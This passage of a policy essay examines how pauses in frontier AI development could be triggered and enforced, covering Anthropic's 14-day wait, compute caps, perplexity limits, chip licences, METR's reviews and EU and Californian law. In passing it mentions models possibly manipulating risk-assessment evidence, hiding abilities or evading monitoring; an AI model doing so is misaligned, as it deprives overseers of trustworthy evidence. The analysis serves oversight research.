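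Anthropic's reporting duties are firmer. In its next Risk Report, due between November 2026 and February 2027, it must address the threshold and cover any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

If the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see the whole report, except for anything the company must legally withhold. Anthropic must send the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to its board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must assess whether the redactions are reasonable, but may not reveal confidential details. A compulsory review could therefore give the public an expert's conclusion and only part of the evidence, much as METR's November assessment did. To its credit, Anthropic had invited METR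 in months before the determination.

Anthropic recommends much more for companies at this threshold than it promises to do itself. Under its recommended industry standard, a company should make a strong argument that a catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. By this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment, so Anthropic advises assessors to consider that the models may have manipulated the evidence. The policy does not require Anthropic to meet this standard before it trains its next model.

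That left Anthropic to decide how to respond. In the amendment, it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow.

Karnofsky had argued that staff would report more honestly once a finding no longer forced the company to stop, and the November determination supports his argument. Anthropic declared that it had met its most important threshold, even though the evidence would have allowed it to keep saying it had not. The drawback is that the finding was easier to make because it had so few consequences.

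### How critics responded

Most of the criticism was about secrecy. Brinsa argues that when a model helps build its successor, outsiders need to act between an advance inside the company and its public disclosure, and that this period could pass before they know about it. Zinner objects that the determination is now based on forecasts that readers cannot see. An outside evaluator could at least examine the data behind the earlier dispute over 1.97.

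Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if faster progress is the danger, but it also means the public is less likely to see evidence that is more useful for explaining the acceleration. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them.

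Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study but wants Congress to subpoena the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Legislators could then examine the evidence and keep it confidential from competitors. He was surprised mainly that other people were surprised, since staff at the leading companies had been warning for some time that progress was speeding up. Cotra, by contrast, called METR's study the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

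After the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. The November determination does not quite fit that prediction, because Anthropic neither denied the crossing nor rewrote the threshold to avoid it, although its July clarification had already narrowed the test. Whether Anthropic ignored the event depends on how it acts on the finding.

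Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. It could make its determination much easier to check, without revealing any research methods, by stating the baseline period it used, how large an acceleration it expects and by what date.

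## Could a pause start without a decision by managers?

A pause can start without a decision by managers if an event or measurement that they cannot reinterpret triggers it. By December 2026, developers had adopted only narrow versions of this. OpenAI expects staff to pause a training or testing run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious security alarm was false. Anthropic added a rule on 30 November, twenty days after telling investors that it had met its AI research threshold. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Anthropic announced longer delays on the same day, but its managers had decided on each one individually.

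### A fixed wait after an event

A fixed wait begins when a model's training ends. Until the wait is over, the developer does not use the model to help build its successor. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. Applying the rule takes little more than tracking dates, because nobody has to establish how dangerous the model is.

Outsiders could check most of this, because training runs leave records of when they ended and research teams leave records of which models they used. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, so people outside the company could in principle look at those records.

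It is less clear which models trigger the wait. It applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The commitment doesn't specify a test or who would apply it, so Anthropic decides which models qualify. It is also unclear whether the frontier means Anthropic's own best model or the best from any company. On the second reading, a new Claude model that beats every earlier Claude but falls just short of OpenAI's best would not trigger the wait. Anthropic could immediately use it to build its successor, even though it would be the strongest research tool the company has ever had.

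A better condition would compare each model with the developer's own previous best on a named set of tests. Alternatively, the developer could skip the comparison and wait after every large training run. It would sometimes wait for a minor model, but a false trigger does little harm if it only limits use of the model for two weeks.

The wait also starts only after training. Developers save working copies of a model throughout a run, and a copy saved two weeks before the end may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If researchers may use that copy, the wait barely slows their work. Safety and security staff may still use the finished model during the wait, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. This is sensible because they need the time. But some alignment research also makes a model more capable, such as a method that makes it follow complicated instructions more reliably.

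How much the 14-day wait slows a developer depends on how often it produces a new model. If it produces one every 120 days, researchers go without the newest model about 12 percent of the time. If progress speeds up until a new model arrives every 30 days, they go without it almost half the time. A fixed wait therefore gets stricter as progress accelerates, unlike a fixed interval between tests, which gets less safe. But a developer with a new model every month would be taking smaller steps, and might argue that no single step advanced the frontier.

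Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an expert agency could lengthen substantially. The wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which again leaves open who judges whether a model qualifies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

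Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

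Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, made a simpler calculation. If Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off to reach a system it can no longer stop, six 14-day waits would delay that system by 84 days. He assumes that nothing improves during a wait. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is presumably why Lifland's figures are lower. Häggström calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Lifland is more positive, describing the 14 days as "non-negligible" and good practice for longer waits.

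### What Anthropic's managers decided case by case

The other measures in the announcement restrict different things, and some of the coverage confused them. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the delay in training as a pause in release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes between them.

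| Measure | What it restricts | What started it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Using a new model for research on improving later ones | The end of training, if the model "advances the frontier" | The 14 days run out |
| Pretraining delay | Starting to train the next model, moved from November to January | A decision by managers | Managers are satisfied with progress on safety and security |
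| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | A decision by managers | Anthropic's misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | A decision by managers | More testing and stronger monitoring |

Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches. It does not affect models already on sale or the training of new ones, and because it applies to "general" release, selected customers could still get early access.

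Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. He did not specify a level of security or a test result that would satisfy him. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the delay and does not determine when it should end.

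Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei was describing the loss to Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so the run that starts in January will probably use better methods than the one planned for November and make up much of the lost time.

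Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Karnofsky had expected a company that paused alone to find it harder to raise money. This first small trial is weak evidence against that, since a six-week pause with an expected end is very different from an open-ended one, and some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was powerful.

### Slowing down or stopping

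In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay from September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce alignment risks, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria, but he considers current models worth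 studying.

Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he should stop the car. After the November essay, he changed the proposed speed in his analogy from 50 to 85. Anthropic would like the law to require the longer wait but won't adopt it alone, and Häggström rejects that condition. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

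Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He doubts that a purely domestic slowdown can make the risk very small, because he thinks that would take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

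Whether a stop is feasible depends largely on China, and nobody in this exchange has much evidence about how its government would respond. But Amodei's measures can be judged against his own target of a year or two. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay things by a few weeks and the proposed legal wait by two to five months. Unless the other parts of Amodei's plan contribute most of the delay, it falls short of the time he says would make the difference.

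### A limit on computing power

Amodei has considered two broader ways to slow the industry. One is to limit the computing power used for AI research and development. The other is "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). CyberScoop reports that he is open to both but more enthusiastic about the second, because it lets developers that build better safeguards move ahead sooner. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power.

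The simplest automatic trigger is a cap on the number of arithmetic operations in a single training run. A developer can calculate this number in advance, so a run that would exceed the cap can be stopped before it starts. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, far fewer than it takes to train current frontier models. Under the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, a developer whose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, but it doesn't have to pause.

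A cap of this kind would become less restrictive as algorithms improved. Anthropic uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as an illustration. At that rate, a developer that stayed at the cap would have nine times the effective compute after two years, or sooner if AI sped up the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who makes the same objection, that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently and not from having more of it. Regulators would have to keep deciding to lower the cap, and companies could lobby against each decision.

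Lifland favours limiting all the computing power that a company spends on AI research, which partly answers this objection because researchers need computing power to discover more efficient algorithms. Under the square-root formula in Ajeya Cotra's analysis of research speed, halving the computing power for experiments would slow algorithmic progress by about 30 percent if research labour stayed the same. But AI models are increasing research labour, and a fourfold increase would more than offset the cut.

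Such a limit also needs a boundary between research and other uses. The same chips can switch between running experiments and answering customers' questions, and a developer could classify an experiment as product testing. A developer could also evade a cap on single runs by splitting one run into several, or by training a small model on a large model's outputs and counting only the small model's run.

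Cloud companies, chip sellers and electricity suppliers can see roughly how much computing power a developer has, but they can't easily see what it is used for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, points out that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues while others pause may take the lead. Verification looks manageable among a handful of American companies with evaluators on site, but it would be much harder between rival states.

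### A test score that blocks the next step

Amodei's preferred design works like the triggers in company safety policies, except that a law would enforce it. Once a model reaches a given level of ability, the developer may not train or deploy it further until the safeguards match. This design has the same measurement problems as those policies. Lifland accepts that a government should be able to block a model, but he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so poor. Officials would therefore make the decision instead of managers, but it still would not be automatic.

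A fully automatic version needs a score that leaves nothing to argue about, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist offered a candidate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Models process text in fragments called tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability p that it gave to the one that actually came next. The average over N tokens is the loss:

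loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the score since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

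He suggests shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. That milestone could be a successor to the tools that now monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The pause would start at a numerical limit, but ending it would require somebody to judge whether the new monitoring worked.

The number also differs between companies for reasons unrelated to ability. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 9 for each. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second appears to have entered Pachocki's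 danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. The companies would also have to use the same text, but OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code. An outside body could hold a secret set of text, but it would have to keep replacing it because a developer could lower its score by training on similar material.

A bigger problem is that models keep improving after pretraining. In a reply on 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The Rupture Brief reports that both had a loss near 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The whole difference came from later training, mainly reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that capping pretraining alone will shift developers' effort to reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

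In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap by studying models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly once a cap gives developers a reason to focus on improvements it doesn't limit.

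Perplexity alone would therefore make a poor ceiling. It could still be a useful warning sign because, unlike any test for dangerous abilities, it takes almost no extra work to monitor throughout a training run.

### Limits built into chips

The most demanding proposals build limits into the chips instead of leaving the decision to the developer's software. In one design that RAND researchers described in 2024, a chip can do only a limited amount of work before it needs a new licence from a regulator or manufacturer. In another of their designs, each chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others, so nobody can assemble enough chips for a very large training run. Yonadav Shavit proposed a milder scheme in 2023, in which chips would regularly record fingerprints of the weights they were training. Inspectors could later use these fingerprints to check what a developer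 had said about a training run.

Unlike the other designs, an expiring licence stops training unless someone approves more, so a divided committee, a late report or an inconclusive test would lead to a pause. With a capability threshold, training continues until someone finds that the model has crossed it.

A chip that needs a licence to keep running could count its operations, but the count wouldn't show whether they were training a weapons adviser or a weather model. Whoever controlled the licences, or stole the keys used to sign them, could shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI developers, by mistake or on purpose. The people with the most to gain from tampering with the chips would also have them in their own buildings. Replacing the millions of chips already installed would take years. Using these licences to pause AI training is still only a proposal.

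A developer could use the idea without new hardware. Its training software could require an outside evaluator to sign a new approval every two weeks, and stop the run if none arrived. The developer could still remove the check, but it would have to do so deliberately, and its own engineers would know.

| Design | What is measured | Who could verify it | What follows | Main way round it | Use in December 2026 |
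|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | The date when training ended | Evaluators with access to company records | No use of the model for capability research | Deciding that a model is no advance; using earlier copies | Anthropic, 14 days, as an experiment |
| Compute limit | Operations in a run, or in all research | Cloud companies, chip sellers, inspectors | The run cannot start or continue | More efficient algorithms; splitting or relabelling runs | The EU uses one to impose duties, not a pause |
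| Score that blocks the next step | Test results or perplexity | An outside body with its own tests | No further training or release until safeguards match | Weak testing; gains that the score leaves out | In some company policies; proposed for law |
| Chip limit | Operations, licences or connections between chips | Chip makers and regulators | The chips stop or slow down | Tampering; older chips | Proposed |

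### What stock exchanges have that AI developers lack

Stock exchanges already pause trading automatically, and large companies with a lot of money at stake accept this. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent, except near the end of the trading day. If the fall reaches 20 percent, the market closes until the next trading day. No official decides whether the fall is serious. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, each time at the 7 percent level.

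The exchanges can do this because their index changes every second, everyone sees the same figure, and it costs nothing extra to produce. METR needed eleven weeks of access to estimate Anthropic's pace, and the result still had a wide margin of error. An exchange with an index that imprecise could not distinguish an ordinary drop from a crash. The exchanges also have an undisputed baseline in yesterday's closing price, while the choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic has doubled its pace.

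Two other features of a trading halt matter as much as the measurement: it applies to everyone at once, so no firm falls behind by obeying it, and it ends automatically. Because a false trigger stops trading for only a quarter of an hour, the exchanges have to show only that a fall was fast, not that it was dangerous. An AI company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, and most of the pauses in safety policies last until someone is satisfied that work can resume.

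If traders expect a trading halt, they may hurry to sell while they still can, which pushes the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at a 5 percent fall and closure for the day at 7 percent. On two of the first four trading days, prices hit the first limit, trading resumed, and prices reached the second within minutes. Regulators then suspended the system. The two limits were so close together that the first halt served mainly as a warning that the market was about to close for the day. In America, however, an industry working group that reviewed the halts of March 2020 concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm.

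AI developers would have similar reasons to rush. A company that expected a ceiling on training in March would start its largest run in February. One that faced a 14-day wait after training might do as much research as possible with the last saved copy before the wait began. Developers can also improve their methods and collect chips during a pause, then advance quickly when it ends. Lifland's estimate that a six-week delay in pretraining gains only two or three days reflects the same problem. A trigger works better if it takes effect with little notice and covers the preparations as well as the run.

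Perplexity is the measure most like a share index, because it is continuous and takes little compute to measure. If developers agreed on which text to use and how to measure perplexity on it, they could set a rule based on how fast loss falls. For example, any developer whose loss falls faster than a certain rate could be required to hold its next run for two weeks while evaluators examine the model. Nobody would need to know which loss is dangerous to apply this rule. Perplexity would miss gains from reinforcement learning, so the rule would need a second measurement for those.

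### When should a rule give way to judgement?

Rules are most valuable when decision-makers are under pressure, as Karnofsky said they were at Anthropic. If the starting event is clear enough, a 14-day wait can begin without anyone judging whether the model is dangerous. Such a rule is also easy to verify, because an evaluator only has to check whether capability researchers used the new model before the fifteenth day.

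Managers using their judgement can respond better to dangers that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic held back its releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing that trigger years earlier. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". So far, the longer pauses have all been managers' decisions, while the one new rule at Anthropic restricts a single use of a model for two weeks.

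This record makes discretion look somewhat better than it is. Managers have every reason to announce a pause, but outsiders rarely hear about it when managers consider one and decide against it. The number of voluntary pauses is therefore weak evidence of how often managers paused when they should have. A rule produces a fairer record because anyone who knows the condition can also count the times it was met and ignored.

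Automatic rules and human judgment work best at different stages of a pause. A rule works well for starting one if the hold is short enough that a false trigger does little damage. Limiting the damage in this way also justifies a more sensitive trigger. During the hold, people can examine what the rule could not measure. Managers should be free to pause earlier or longer than the rule requires, but they should need agreement from someone with no stake in the model to end the hold early.

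Amodei proposes a legal wait of roughly this form, with a fixed minimum that an agency may lengthen. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and training inside a company, through a defined procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This goes further than Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a power to block deployment but warned against overly broad regulation.

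Anthropic's own wait lacks the last safeguard. Constantin reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer, but the managers whom the rule is supposed to bind can also end it.

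## Who can hold a developer to its triggers?

The European Commission has the most legal power over a developer, because it can press the developer to take a model off the European market and fine it for refusing. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. In both places, the developer still writes the thresholds and is the first to judge whether a model has reached them. The other possible enforcers work for the developer, depend on it for access, or compete with it.

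| Possible enforcer | What they can see | What they can demand | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers | Everything | Tests, safeguards, reports | Training, internal use and release |
| Board of directors | Mostly what managers report | More information, changes to policy | Anything, if it will overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
| Employees | Their own part of the work | Protection from retaliation | Nothing directly |
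| Outside reviewers | What the company agrees to show | Whatever their contract promises | Nothing |
| Regulators | Reports that the law requires | Varies by law | Release in the EU; in California they can only fine |
| Rival developers | Released models and public reports | Nothing | Nothing, without an agreement |

### Officers, boards and employees

Officers could stop a training run the same day a trigger is met, but they are the people the trigger is meant to restrain. A board has the authority to overrule them but usually lacks the information to know when it should. For instance, OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, but it first has to learn that something is wrong.

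Directors who use that authority also risk losing their seats. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A director considering blocking a valuable model would remember this, even though the dispute was not about a capability threshold.

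The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is intended to end directors' dependence on the chief executive's account. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), an independent committee of each company's board should receive reports from the teams that run the safety controls and from internal and external auditors. The committee should also make sure the company fixes any problems the reports identify, but the accord is voluntary.

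Employees are the most likely to notice an undisclosed breach. An engineer may know that a training run continued after a test result that should have stopped it. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

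These provisions don't cover a researcher who works on making models more capable. California's general whistleblower law would protect that researcher for reporting a suspected legal violation, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Vague triggers are even harder to enforce. If a policy promises to stop training when a model scores 50 percent on a list of tasks, an employee can show that the model scored 55 percent and training continued. It is harder to show that managers failed to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

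### What outside reviewers can do

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a long section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its case rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's controls would probably limit much of the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

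Three METR researchers wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), working solely from the internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's feedback.

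Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

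The argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited gets weaker with every new model. If the reviewers are right, Anthropic needs much better evidence about its safeguards before its models become capable of the harm in question, and that could happen within one or two model generations. Yet the review did not require Anthropic to do anything. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on automated research, accepting the conclusion but finding the evidence inadequate. A company can receive any number of such verdicts without being required to stop.

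Anthropic has since offered better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published five days before the misalignment review, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) gives the details in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

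How much this changes will depend on how Anthropic interprets those categories. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November study of its own research pace to avoid helping other developers go faster. The short list of examples doesn't include that reason, but a broad reading of "model architectures" could cover much of the same material.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The paper quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI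 companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people under audit.

Gyges is right about authority. The lack of independence is a serious weakness when a reviewer must judge whether a risk is acceptable, because assumptions that favor the developer can go unnoticed. It matters less when the reviewer is checking a plain fact, such as whether researchers used a new model before Anthropic's 14-day wait ended. The misalignment reviewers also did not seem afraid to offend their hosts.

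Legislation could provide the missing authority, because a company could not withdraw access that the law required. Amodei includes embedded evaluators among five principles he wants Congress to enact.

### What the law requires

A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) accepts something close to a real if-then commitment. For weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, it must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, including at least one that its present model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must take whatever steps are needed, such as withholding or withdrawing the model, then add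 safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding.

The chapter therefore requires a threshold, a response and, in effect, a pause. The company decides what is acceptable, but it must justify its criteria to the EU's AI Office, which also receives a report on each model. For most models, the company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it has searched properly and found none who are qualified. An official with no stake in the release thus gets both the company's reasoning and some evidence to test it against, to a greater degree than under any of the American laws.

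Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act it is based on is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that developers restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that refuse.

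The Code may limit the freedom Anthropic gained by rewriting its own policy. That policy lets the company go ahead with a model that falls short of the standard it recommends for the industry, but the Code would still require the company to find the risk acceptable first. Anthropic could try to define "acceptable" by citing its competitors' practices, though it would have to defend that definition to a regulator.

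California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach. It applies in full to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic abilities, apply safeguards, and manage the risk from using models internally. The statute doesn't set those thresholds or require a pause, but it makes it unlawful for a developer to break its own framework or to make a false or misleading statement about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

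For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. A Californian fine would still embarrass a company that markets itself on safety, but it would not outweigh the cost of delaying a leading model by a few weeks.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, even if that promise had been in the legally binding document. The promise may well not have been there, because Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for legal purposes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who calls this framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy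 and says it has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. A company that can be fined for breaking the promises in its legal framework has an obvious reason to put its boldest ones elsewhere. California could reduce that incentive by requiring the legal framework to include every safety commitment that a developer advertises.

New York came closer to requiring developers to stop. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban, aligned most of the text with SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to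 $1 million and $3 million. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

| Text | Must a developer set thresholds? | Must it respond? | Must it pause? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Yes, measurable ones | Yes | Yes, until it finds the risk acceptable | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
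| SB 53 | It must describe how it sets and assesses them | As its own framework provides | Only if its framework requires it | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | No | It should fix the problems that auditors find | No | None |

### Washington in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. PPC Land (2026) notes that it resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. According to O'Brien (2026), Trump's own doubts had led him to postpone a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks before signing this one.

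Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. The withdrawal did not result from a finding under Anthropic's safety policy. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

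The episode showed that a government can take a leading company's best models off the market within days, and that the company will comply. The models were unavailable for 19 days, longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait, and Anthropic's managers had no say in when that period began.

The order, though, is a poor model for a trigger. Export controls are meant to govern what foreigners can obtain. They do not set a capability threshold that a developer can read in advance and prepare for, or a restart condition that it can work towards. Officials with that much discretion could stop a harmless model for political reasons or let a dangerous one through. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government would not disclose how its testing framework worked. Forcing a model off the market also does not by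 itself stop the company from training the next one.

Officials have some evidence of their own. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes agreements under which those three companies give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024. If the centre published which test results would lead it to object to a release, developers could plan for a government trigger.

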